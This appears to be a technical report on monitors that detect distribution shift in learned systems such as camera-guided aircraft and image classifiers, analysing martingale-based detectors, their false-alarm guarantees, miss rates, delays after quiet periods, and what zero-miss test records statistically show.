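# Missed distribution shifts in monitors of learned systems: test results and formal guarantees

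## What does a shift monitor do, and what counts as a miss?

A distribution shift monitor watches the data reaching a learned system and raises an alert when those data stop following the distribution the system was built for. A learned system here means any program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, such as an image classifier or a robot's vision module. Such programs tend to work well on data that resemble their training examples but may not on other data, and the people who run them often cannot check every answer.

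Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a monitor for a simulated aircraft that taxies along a runway using an outside camera. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the plane is from the centre line, and a simple controller steers it back. The network learned only from morning pictures. Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxi runs: 295 in the morning, 344 in the afternoon and 361 between 5pm and 10pm. The monitor starts with the morning and afternoon runs as examples of normal conditions, then receives the evening runs one at a time, earliest first. Just after 5pm, the pictures still look much like afternoon ones. After about 6:20pm, the plane consistently fails to taxi down the runway, so a useful alert has to come before then.

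### What can shift

A distribution gives the probability of each kind of observation, and a shift is a change in the distribution compared with some reference period. Researchers who study data streams call this concept drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives each moment t its own distribution D_t and defines drift as D_t ≠ D_s for at least one pair of moments t and s.

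Most work sorts shifts by what changes. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer, or label.

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change, but the relation of labels to inputs stays put. In symbols, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
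- **Label shift**: the labels change in frequency, while each label goes on producing the same kind of input. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, had medical diagnosis in mind, where diseases cause symptoms. In a flu season more patients have flu, but flu looks the way it always did.
- **Concept shift**: the relation of labels to inputs changes, so P(Y|X) is different. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) the example is a moved threshold. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, the same patients with the same readings get new labels, and P(X) need not move at all.

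Dusk on the runway is mostly covariate shift, because the pictures darken but a given picture still corresponds to the same distance from the centre line. A steady crosswind that left the plane more often on one side would be closer to label shift. Luo and colleagues also tested a camera knocked slightly askew, which changes the pictures and can also change the distance a given picture corresponds to. Real changes are often mixed like this. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations change its symptoms, which breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

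Shifts also differ in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes sudden changes from slow ones and from ones that come back, as seasons do. The knocked camera is a sudden shift, while nightfall is a slow one. The difference matters for counting misses because a slow shift has no obvious starting point from which to time the monitor's response.

Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a shifted distribution from a rare event without several samples. If fog covers the runway on one morning in fifty, a single foggy picture is rare but normal, whereas fog on ten mornings in a row suggests that something has changed. They therefore do not intend their monitor to step in when something odd appears during a single run. They also use only one of the roughly thirty pictures from each taxi run. Pictures from the same run resemble each other, so thirty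 foggy ones may be hardly more evidence than one. A distribution can also shift without any single strange input. Hinder and colleagues mention drift that consists only of a change in how several features correlate, which a person looking at the data would almost certainly overlook.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs reference data, a statistic, a threshold and a rule for alerting. A crude monitor for the runway could use the daytime pictures as reference data and compute the gap between their average brightness and that of the last twenty pictures. It would alert when the gap exceeds a set value. Most detectors, as Hinder and colleagues describe them, collect one or two windows of data, summarise each, compute how dissimilar the summaries are, and put the result on a common scale. The last step matters because a brightness gap of twelve units can't be interpreted without knowing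 how often chance alone produces a gap that large. In the monitor of Luo and colleagues, the statistic is a running score that rises whenever a small neural network correctly guesses which of two pictures is newer.

Other monitors track the system's errors instead of its inputs. Errors are closer to what the operator cares about, but measuring them requires correct labels, which may arrive late or never.

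Four terms describe how well a monitor works:

- A **false alarm** is an alert when no shift has occurred. Statisticians call it a type I error.
- A **miss** is the absence of an alert within the allowed time although a shift has occurred, a type II error.
- **Power** is the probability of an alert under a given shift, and so equals one minus the miss rate for that shift.
- **Detection delay** is the number of observations between the start of the shift and the alert.

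There are two common ways to limit false alarms. One is to cap the probability that the monitor ever raises one, however long it runs. The other is to set a minimum for the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) pairs the average run length with the average delay among runs that did not stop too early. A monitor with an average run length of 10,000 will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas one with a 1% cap probably never will.

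Most of the mathematics relies on two further ideas. The first is exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Suppose three taxi runs give three pictures of different brightness. If nothing changes between runs, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6. If night is falling, the order from brightest to darkest becomes close to certain. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, if a bag holds two red balls and a blue one, and you draw all three without putting any back, each draw changes the odds for the next, but the blue ball is still equally likely to come first, second or last.

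Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the reference period had 80% clear weather, 15% cloud and 5% rain, and the current period has 60%, 25% and 15%, the distance is 0.20, because the largest difference is the drop in the probability of clear weather from 0.80 to 0.60.

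### What a miss rate depends on

The meaning of a statement such as "this monitor misses 5% of shifts" depends on choices that differ between papers and that papers sometimes do not state.

Whether an alert counts as a miss depends on the deadline. Luo and colleagues compared three monitors on the nightfall runs, and the mean alert times were 5:12pm, 5:30pm and 7:25pm. An alert at 7:25pm is a success if any alert before the evening ends at 10pm counts as a detection, but a miss if the alert has to come before the plane starts leaving the runway at about 6:20pm.

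*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) builds the deadline into the definition of a successful alert. If the change comes at time γ and the allowed window is ξ observations long, an alert at time τ succeeds only if γ ≤ τ < γ + ξ, and all alerts inside the window count equally. The classical theory minimises expected delay, so a very late alert still has some value. Which is better depends on the use, but the window seems more realistic for an aircraft heading off the runway.

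For slow shifts, the evaluator must also decide where the window starts. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, count the maximum delay from the end of the transition, which gives the detector extra time. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) has a similar limit and recommends a longer one for gradual drifts, because a shorter one increases the number of misses. That is reasonable, but it makes the miss rate partly the evaluator's choice. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that a detector could look perfect despite an unacceptable delay under an earlier score, which only required an alert before the next change. Their own measure of delay leaves out missed drifts, so a monitor that catches only the easy shifts can have a very short average delay. They therefore advise reading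 it alongside the share of drifts caught.

A test scenario in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), on a system that predicts interference, shows how much the miss rate can depend on the deadline for detection. A mild change in load came first, and a new source of interference joined 5,000 samples later. The detector caught the load change in about half the runs. In the rest, its first alert came only once the new source had joined. These late runs count as detections if there is no deadline, and the paper does not list the scenario among those with misses. A deadline just before the new source's arrival would make the miss rate around one half. A much shorter deadline would probably raise it further, since this detector tends to need thousands of samples to notice a change in load alone.

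A miss rate also depends on which shifts it averages over. In the same paper, each scenario had 100 runs, and in three of the scenarios the detector missed the change in 22%, 26% and 2% of runs. Each figure is the miss rate for one named shift, repeated with fresh randomness. Combining them into a single miss rate requires assuming how often each kind of shift will occur. If the three kinds are equally common, the average is 16.7%. If 90% of shifts are the kind missed 2% of the time and the other two kinds split the rest equally, the average for the same detector is 4.2% (own arithmetic).

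Published miss rates come both from repeated runs of one shift and from tests across many shifts. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) reports a miss probability and uses many random seeds of the same dataset, which repeats one shift. Luo and colleagues also repeat one shift in their nightfall tests, with 100 trials of the same sunset. Cerqueira and colleagues test seven datasets and four types of drift, each both abrupt and gradual. Their figures therefore describe a population of shifts, but the researchers assembled that population, and nobody knows how closely it matches the shifts a deployed system will meet.

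### Shift and harm

The definition of a miss also depends on whether harmless shifts count. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, demonstrate this with a standard control problem, a cart that must balance a hinged pole by moving left and right. They trained a small neural network as the controller and then changed the strength of gravity, the length of the pole and its mass. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. For each setting they ran 100 simulations and measured how likely the resulting motion would have been under the training conditions and how far the system stayed from breaking the safety rule.

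Likelihood was highest at the training setting and fell sharply at many others, but the safety margin stayed high at many of those other settings. On average, the controller handled changes in the pole's mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and within a certain range of pole lengths.

Suppose a monitor is watching the cart when the mass of the pole changes, and it stays silent. That is a miss if every shift counts, but if only harmful shifts count, the silence was correct and an alert would have been a mistake. The definition of harm therefore affects which alerts are false alarms as well as which silences are misses. Podkopaev and Ramdas make the definition exact by choosing a tolerance, such as a ten-point drop in accuracy, and calling a shift harmful only if the system's expected loss rises by more than that. In one of their harmless examples, the data form two well-separated groups,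 and the share of one group falls from 70% to 30%. The shift is large, but a classifier that separated the groups before still does. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) adds a practical reason not to alert on such shifts: overcautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue, which endangers patients.

Luo and colleagues reasonably object that a monitor of performance may warn only after performance has dropped. They give the example of a bolt that loosens slowly, holds, and then falls out. Their monitor raised an alert at 5:12pm, more than an hour before the plane began to fail consistently. A strict harm-based definition might count that alert as false, even though an operator would want it. Neither definition seems right for every purpose, and a miss rate computed under one cannot be used as a miss rate under the other.

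### A guarantee and a frequency

A claim about a monitor's errors can rest on a proof or on counting errors in tests. Luo and colleagues prove that if the new data are exchangeable with the reference data, the probability that their monitor ever alerts is at most a chosen number ε, which they set to 0.01. The proof holds for every distribution that meets this condition, so it applies equally to the runway pictures and the chemical measurements of wine on which they tested the monitor. It does not cover data that break exchangeability for a harmless reason, such as successive frames from one taxi run.

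For misses they report a frequency: the monitor alerted in every trial that contained a shift. This describes those trials without any assumptions, but applying it to other shifts requires a separate argument. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has the same split. The probability of a false alarm has a guaranteed limit, while the time to detect a harmful shift is only a quantity the designer wants to reduce.

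The reason is that "no shift" is a single condition, D_t = D_s for all times, while "shift" is only the denial of that condition and covers changes of every size in every feature. Many distributions satisfy "no shift", but exchangeability means that under any of them the newest of three pictures is the darkest with probability 1/3 (ignoring ties), whatever the light and the weather. Under a shift, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and it could still be 1/3 if something other than brightness changed. Hinder and colleagues point out that the data needed to detect a change grows without limit as the change gets smaller, and conclude that avoiding type II errors altogether is not feasible.

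## How can a monitor guarantee few false alarms and promise nothing about misses?

Luo and colleagues have a network guess which of two pictures is newer. They treat each guess as a bet at even odds, and a long winning streak as evidence of a shift. When there is no shift, each guess has exactly a 50% chance of being right, and the false-alarm guarantee relies on this. Under a shift, that chance depends on what changed and on what the network has learned, and the proof does not cover that case.

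### The guessing game and its score

Luo and colleagues first divide the reference pictures into a held-back random sample, an older group and a newer group. In the nightfall test, they split 639 daytime pictures into 213 held-back pictures and 213 training pairs. Each pair has one older and one newer picture in shuffled order, and the network learns to pick the newer one. The time stamps serve as labels, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

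After deployment, each taxi run yields one new picture. The monitor pairs it with a random held-back picture, shuffles the two, and records whether the network picks the new one. The new picture then joins the recent group, and the network trains a little further before the next run. Without this retraining, the network could recognise only the kinds of change already in the reference pictures.

When there is no shift, the network is right half the time, however good or bad it is. Suppose a pair consists of a bright picture and a dark one, and the network picks the dark one as the newer. It would make the same choice whichever came first. If the data are exchangeable, the dark picture is newer with probability 1/2, so the network is right with probability 1/2.

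The monitor turns the guesses into a score:

M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n

Here n is the number of guesses so far, S_n is the number of right ones, and e is about 2.718. The score starts at 1. A right guess multiplies it by 1.46 and a wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54 (own arithmetic). If the guesses are right, right, wrong, right, the score goes from 1 to 1.46, 2.14, 1.15 and then 1.68. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes 46% of his current money on each guess at even odds would have the same amount in dollars.

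The average of 1.46 and 0.54 is 1, so while the network is right half the time, the expected next score equals the current score. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1, never goes negative and serves as evidence against "no shift".

By Doob's inequality, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches a threshold C is at most 1/C. (Many later papers call this special case Ville's inequality.) Suppose the score reached 100 in 2% of deployments without a shift, and the gambler stopped playing whenever it did. He would have at least 100 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so his average would be at least 2. But fair bets can't raise his average above the 1 he started with, so the score can reach 100 in at most 1% of these deployments. Luo and colleagues alert at 100 for this reason.

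### What the proof needs

The argument requires each guess to have a one-half chance of being right, given everything that happened before. Being right half the time overall is not enough. For example, a network could be either right every time or wrong every time, with equal odds. Each guess taken alone would be right with probability 1/2, but the score would pass 100 in half of all deployments. This network satisfies the lemma stated by Luo and colleagues, which requires only exchangeable guesses with the correct overall frequency, so the lemma's condition as worded is too weak.

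Their monitor meets the stricter condition if it compares each new picture with a held-back picture it has not used before, because then nothing in the past indicates which of the two is newer. Reusing a held-back picture can break the condition. In the extreme case, the held-back set is a single picture and the network always guesses that the brighter picture is newer. If the held-back picture is very dark, the network will be right almost every time without any shift. The chance of 13 right guesses in a row, enough for a false alarm, is 1/14, or about 7% (own arithmetic).

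*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) derives the correct odds for a reused reference set. The n reference values divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Without a shift, the chance that observation number t lands in a particular gap is (1 + k)/(n + t), where k is the number of earlier observations that landed there. With one reference picture and 12 brighter pictures so far, the chance that the next is also brighter is 13/14. A monitor that bets at these odds keeps its false-alarm bound however often it reuses the reference data. With 213 held-back pictures, the error from reuse is probably small over the first few dozen guesses.

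The proof doesn't require the network to be accurate. A network whose output was random and unrelated to the pictures would satisfy every condition. It would have at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, but also at most a 1% chance of raising an alert at nightfall. Since the theorem holds even for a network this poor, it can't imply anything about misses.

### The tests

Luo and colleagues compared their monitor with two conformal test martingales, which also bet against "no shift" but use ranks instead of guesses. The method comes from *Retrain or not retrain* (2021). It scores how strange each new observation is, here by the distance to its nearest neighbour, and ranks that score among the scores of all observations so far. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely. If strange observations become common, a gambler who bets on extreme ranks gets richer. One baseline measures distance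 between raw pixels, and the other between features from a pretrained network. Both alert when the gambler's wealth reaches 100 times the starting amount, so all three monitors have the same 1% bound on false alarms.

They had very different miss rates. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the table are collections of small photographs. Luo and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to them, such as fog, blur and noise, with 100 trials for each kind.

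| Test | Recency monitor | Conformal martingale | Conformal martingale on network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightfall: misses | 0% | 34% | 1% |
| Nightfall: mean steps to alert | 14.45 | 161.18 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-100: misses | 0% | 32% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100: mean steps to alert | 68.8 | 125.1 | 195.7 |
| CIFAR-10: misses | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10: mean steps to alert | 59.4 | 128.0 | 79.0 |

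The average delays on CIFAR include only trials that ended in an alert, which favors the baselines. The new monitor was not always the fastest. It took an average of 315.8 steps to detect JPEG compression of the CIFAR-10 images, while the martingale on network features took 36.1. The plain conformal martingale missed that shift in all 100 trials.

In the camera-angle test, the new monitor alerted in all 100 trials with a tilted camera, after 21.8 steps on average, and in none of the 100 trials with a straight one. Nightfall may have been easier to detect because the network's training pairs contrasted morning with afternoon, so it had probably learned something about how light changes during the day. The reference pictures for the camera test came from random times and all had the same angle, so the network had no examples of a change in angle to learn from.

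In a separate test of 300 trials with no shift, the new monitor raised false alarms in two, at steps 44 and 57. That rate of 0.67% is below the guaranteed maximum of 1%. The alert at step 57 required the network to get at least 40 of 57 pairs right by chance (own arithmetic). One conformal martingale raised two false alarms and the other raised one.

The hardware test used a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers by camera towards a docking target. After 30 clean training episodes, Luo and colleagues added one white strip to the target after each episode to imitate chipping paint. The monitor alerted at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither baseline alerted before the failure. This was a single run, so it shows that an early alert is possible on real hardware but gives no miss rate.

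Luo and colleagues do not claim that these results are a guarantee. They write that a monitor generally cannot guarantee the time to an alert unless it alerts constantly, because a shift can be too small to distinguish from no shift. They also say that an adversary who can choose any shift could evade any algorithm, but they consider such shifts unlikely in practice. That seems fair for accidents such as a knocked camera, though accidental shifts can also be hard to detect.

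A follow-up paper, *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024), ran the same score on several signals at once to find the cause of a shift. One monitor tracked the camera pictures and another tracked the plane's estimated position and heading errors. In 100 trials of each condition, there were again no misses and no false alarms. The mean delay was 14.92 steps for added camera noise and 21.73 for an unfamiliar airport, compared with 38.10 and 62.80 for the conformal baseline, which also had no misses. The 1% bound applies to each score separately, so with two scores the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 2% (own arithmetic).

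Hindy and colleagues also built a monitor specifically for brightness. It alerted an average of about 18 steps after brightness changed, and never alerted for camera noise or the new airport. They wanted this so that an alert would point to a particular cause. The monitor has the same false-alarm guarantee as the others, even though it missed two of the three shifts every time.

### How accurate the network has to be

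The formula limits what the monitor can detect, but the tests provide little evidence about those limits because the network usually performed far above them. An alert takes at least 13 episodes, because twelve right guesses in a row bring the score to 95 and thirteen bring it to 140 (own arithmetic). In the nightfall trial that Luo and colleagues plot, the alert came at step 13, the earliest possible. The average of 14.45 means the network typically made one mistake or none. If the docking robot had failed within 12 episodes of the first white strip, no sequence of guesses could have produced an alert in time.

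Logarithms make the long-run behaviour easy to calculate. A right guess adds 0.38 to the logarithm of the score and a wrong guess subtracts 0.62. If the network is right with probability p, the average change per episode is

0.38p − 0.62(1 − p) = p − 0.62

The score therefore tends to grow only if accuracy exceeds 62%. At 80% accuracy, its natural logarithm rises by an average of 0.18 per episode, and the score typically reaches 100 after about 26 episodes. At 70%, that takes about 58 episodes. At 60%, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.02 per episode, and the score drifts towards zero (own arithmetic).

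A lucky streak can still produce an alert below 62%, and Doob's inequality gives a limit on how likely that is. Suppose each guess is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Find the positive power r for which

p × 1.46^r + (1 − p) × 0.54^r = 1

With that r, the score raised to the power r is a test martingale, even though the network now guesses better than chance. The score reaches 100 exactly when its r-th power reaches 100^r, so the probability of ever alerting is at most 100^(−r). This limit is 46% at 60% accuracy, where r is 0.17, and 7% at 55% accuracy, where r is 0.585 (own arithmetic). Even with unlimited time, the monitor would therefore miss at least 54% of shifts that hold its network at 60% accuracy, and at least 93% of those that hold it at 55%.

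Shifts like this need not be exotic. Suppose fog covers the runway on 5% of mornings in the reference period and on 25% afterwards, and nothing else changes. When exactly one picture in a pair is foggy, the best guess is that the foggy one is newer. When both are foggy or both are clear, there is nothing to go on. The best possible accuracy is

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.60

where 0.725 is the probability that the two pictures match. A fivefold increase in fog is a change that an operator would probably want to know about, but this monitor would be more likely than not to miss it, even with a perfect network and unlimited time (own arithmetic).

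The score that Luo and colleagues chose eventually grows large only if the network's accuracy is above 62%. If accuracy stays below that, the score tends towards zero, even when accuracy is below 50% and a gambler could profit by betting against the network. This qualifies their remark that, in theory, any martingale built from such guesses would eventually grow large if the chance of a right guess is not one half.

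Retraining can change the network's accuracy over time. A network that starts at 55% after a shift may reach 80% once it has seen enough new pictures, and the score would then recover. This may have happened in the JPEG test. An alert at step n requires the share of right guesses so far to be at least 0.62 + 4.6/n. At step 313, roughly the average for CIFAR-100, that is 63.5% (own arithmetic). The network may have been slightly above 62% throughout, or it may have started near 50% and improved. In either case, the shift was close to the limit of what the monitor could detect in the 500 steps available. But retraining can't help with the fog, because no network could exceed 60% there.

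### Quiet time before a shift

In the nightfall and camera tests, and in the detection tests by Hindy and colleagues, the monitor started with a score of 1 at about the moment the shift began. A real monitor may run for months before anything changes, and its score falls during that time.

The score falls because the stake is fixed. During quiet time the network is right half the time, so the logarithm of the score drops by 0.12 per episode on average. Doob's inequality concerns the expected score, which stays at 1 because a few very lucky deployments have huge scores. But after 100 quiet episodes a typical score is about 0.000006, and an alert then requires about 44 right guesses in a row, compared with 13 at the start. Every three further quiet episodes add roughly one more (own arithmetic).

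The nightfall alert would come later after such a wait. With a network that was right 90% of the time, the monitor would typically need about 59 episodes to raise an alert after 100 quiet ones, but only about 16 with a fresh score (own arithmetic). On the simulated evening, 59 episodes take about 50 minutes, so the alert would still come before the failures start at about 6:20pm, but after 200 quiet episodes it would come too late.

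Hindy and colleagues ran one test where quiet time could matter. They simulated 1,000 iterations in which shifts arrived at random, on average every 50 or every 100 iterations, and repaired the system after each alert. The monitored plane never crashed, while a plane on a fixed maintenance schedule crashed between three and six times on average. They say an unrepaired shift could lead to a crash within 45 iterations. The monitored plane therefore did better than the formula would predict for a score left to run through long quiet periods. They may have restarted the score at some point, or most shifts may have taken much longer than 45 iterations to cause a crash.

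Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that this problem occurs more generally in a related family of monitors. If the bet is constant, the expected delay in detecting a shift grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period before it. They also tested a conformal monitor that adjusts its bets. When the average of a stream of numbers rose by one standard deviation, the monitor's median delay was 24 observations if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 quiet observations.

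### Better bets

The 62% threshold comes from staking 46% each time. A gambler who staked 20% would profit at any accuracy above 55%, and at 60% accuracy he would typically reach 100 in about 230 episodes. But he would need at least 26 episodes to get there, even if every guess were right. A 5% stake lowers the threshold to 51% and raises the minimum to 95 episodes (own arithmetic). The best stake depends on the network's accuracy under the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

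One solution is to adjust the stake according to past results. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, do this for a classifier that learns to tell two distributions apart. They update the stake with the online Newton step, which generally raises it when recent bets would have paid off and lowers it when they would not. The false-alarm bound still holds because the gambler fixes each stake before seeing the outcome. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, with this adaptive stake, the test is certain to alert eventually if the classifier's long-run error rate stays below one half, so a classifier whose accuracy settled at 55% or 60% would be enough.

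When the advantage is small, the score still takes a long time to grow. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that, for a fixed classifier, the logarithm of the score grows in the long run by at least the square of the classifier's advantage over one half per observation. An advantage of 0.1 guarantees a gain of 0.01 per observation, while an advantage of 0.05 guarantees only 0.0025. At those rates, the score takes about 460 and 1,840 observations, respectively, to reach 100 (own arithmetic). A shift that gives the classifier only a small advantage may therefore go unreported for longer than the operator can wait, even though an alert is certain eventually.

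Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider bets that depend on how confident the classifier is, which would make a large difference in the fog example. The original monitor stakes just as much on pairs where both pictures are foggy or both are clear, even though the network can only guess on those pairs. If the gambler sat them out, he would bet on only 27.5% of all pairs but win 86% of those bets. Even with the original 46% stake, his score would typically reach 100 in about 70 episodes (own arithmetic).

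A monitor can also use several bets at once. If ten gamblers with different strategies each start with a tenth of the money, their combined fortune is still a test martingale, so the 1% bound holds for the group. But a gambler who wins alone has to multiply his share by 1,000 instead of 100. With the 46% stake, this takes 19 right guesses in a row instead of 13 (own arithmetic).

Kuang and Xia tested a mixture like this. One of their monitors detects observations that are generally higher or lower than the reference values, another detects observations that are more or less spread out, and a third splits its money equally between the two. The observations were an image classifier's uncertainty about each of a series of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. With 20 reference pictures, the first monitor took 28 observations to alert in 80% of trials, and the mixture took 40. With 50 reference pictures,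 the numbers were 20 and 26, so covering a second kind of shift added a modest delay.

### Restarts and what they cost

Mixing different stakes does not solve the problem of quiet time. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that it handles uncertainty about what the data will look like after a change, but not about when the change will come. One remedy is to restart the score from 1 at regular intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is up to 1% each week, a monitor that restarts every Monday can have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm over a year (own arithmetic).

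The 1954 CUSUM procedure effectively restarts whenever the score reaches a new low. *Testing randomness* (2019) defines a version for conformal martingales that alerts when the current score is at least c times some earlier score. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios of the current score to every earlier score, while CUSUM uses only the largest ratio. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the classical forms of both procedures require very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. The conformal versions, and the more general *E-detectors* (2022), need much weaker assumptions.

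Neither procedure keeps the lifetime bound on false alarms. With a threshold of c, each guarantees only an average of at least c observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 100 would therefore guarantee an average of only 100 episodes, which is too few for most uses. *Retrain or not retrain* sets the CUSUM threshold at 10,000 and the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold at 1,000,000, while the ordinary score alerts at 100.

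Liu and colleagues found a way to restart without losing the lifetime bound. They divide the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times, giving a small share to each possible start. A gambler keeps his share in cash until he begins, so he loses nothing during quiet time. The shares add up to 1, so the combined fortune remains a valid test score. Later gamblers start with less, but the shares shrink slowly enough that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet time. In their tests on photographs, with 1,000 reference images and a corruption introduced after 8,000 clean pictures, this monitor took a median of 51 observations to detect the corruption, compared with 245 for the earlier conformal monitor.

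The table applies these methods to the score of Luo and colleagues and shows how many correct guesses in a row would be enough to trigger an alert after a typical quiet period. The numbers were calculated for this report, using the shares that Liu and colleagues propose.

| | Original score | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Money divided among start times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quiet time | 13 | 25 | 15 |
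| 100 quiet episodes | 44 | 25 | 34 |
| 1,000 quiet episodes | 329 | 25 | 42 |
| False-alarm guarantee | at most 1% ever | at least 10,000 episodes on average | at most 1% ever |

Some of this delay is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that under a lifetime bound on false alarms, the worst-case delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the quiet time before the shift, even when both distributions are known exactly. An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm would probably do better with CUSUM, while one whose alerts ground a fleet of aircraft may prefer the longer delay.

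### When the network stays at one half

All of these methods need the network to do better than chance. If a shift occurs but the network's chance of being right is still one half at every guess, whatever happened before, the score is still a test martingale. Doob's inequality therefore still applies and limits the probability of a correct alert to 1%, so the miss rate is at least 99%. Adaptive stakes and mixtures don't change this, because every way of betting is fair at even odds. CUSUM would eventually alert, but no sooner than it would have without the shift.

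A network may pick the new picture only half the time even when the shift is large. Suppose it always picks the brighter picture, and the weather changes so that very bright and very dark days both become more common. If the two effects balance, the new picture is still brighter half the time. Kuang and Xia tested this kind of change with a stream of numbers whose average stayed the same while the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5. After 1,000 observations, their monitor for higher or lower values and two conformal martingales had almost never alerted, but the monitor for spread had alerted in nearly every trial.

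Retraining gives the network of Luo and colleagues a chance to learn that unusually bright and unusually dark pictures both tend to be new, but whether it does depends on the network, the training and the number of new pictures. Conformal martingales can have a more basic problem, because they add each new observation to the pool they compare against. In their 2021 work on harmful shifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingales did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the first observation, because all the data came from the same shifted distribution and were therefore exchangeable. When the shift came a little later, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of the runs, although it had reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

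## What do 100 tests without a miss show?

The monitor built by Luo and colleagues alerted in all 100 of its nightfall trials. A monitor that misses 1% of the time would still have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 independent tests without a miss. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance is about 1 in 38,000 (own arithmetic). So 100 tests without a miss make a high miss rate very unlikely, but they can't distinguish a low miss rate from zero.

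### From a clean record to a bound

Let q be the miss rate and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent and q is the same in each, the probability of a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, q is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is best known in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) wrote about records without an event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications so far, provided there were more than 30 patients.

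| Tests, all without a miss | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(The figures in the table were calculated for this report.) Showing that a miss rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests without a miss. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that catching 30 of 30 dangerous situations cannot prove with high confidence that a warning system's miss rate is below 5%. This is consistent with the table, since the proof would take 59 tests without a miss (also calculated for this report). To get around the problem, they tune the warning threshold under a different kind of guarantee.

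The 95% means that, whatever the true miss rate is, a series of tests will produce a bound below it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this monitor has a 95% probability of missing fewer than 3% of shifts, because that probability also depends on how likely different miss rates seemed before the tests.

### One evening, a hundred times

All 100 nightfall trials use the same set of 361 simulated evening runs. The trials probably differ only in which picture the monitor takes from each run, the split of the reference pictures and the training of the network. If those choices are fresh each time, the trials are independent, and the 3% bound holds for that evening. But the trials cover only one evening, so the bound for evenings in general is 95%, the same as after one clean test. Similarly, the camera trials all use one tilted camera position, so they provide no bound for a smaller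 tilt.

Repeated runs can also share more than the shift. If 100 trials came in ten batches, and the trials in each batch always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 26% instead of 3% (own arithmetic). Reusing one trained network for many runs could easily create batches like this.

The tests on corrupted photographs add 30 combinations of image collection and corruption, with 100 trials each and no misses. Pooling all 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.1%, but only for the average miss rate over the 30 combinations. One combination could still have a miss rate of 3% if the others had none, and 3% is also the upper bound from that combination's 100 trials alone (own arithmetic).

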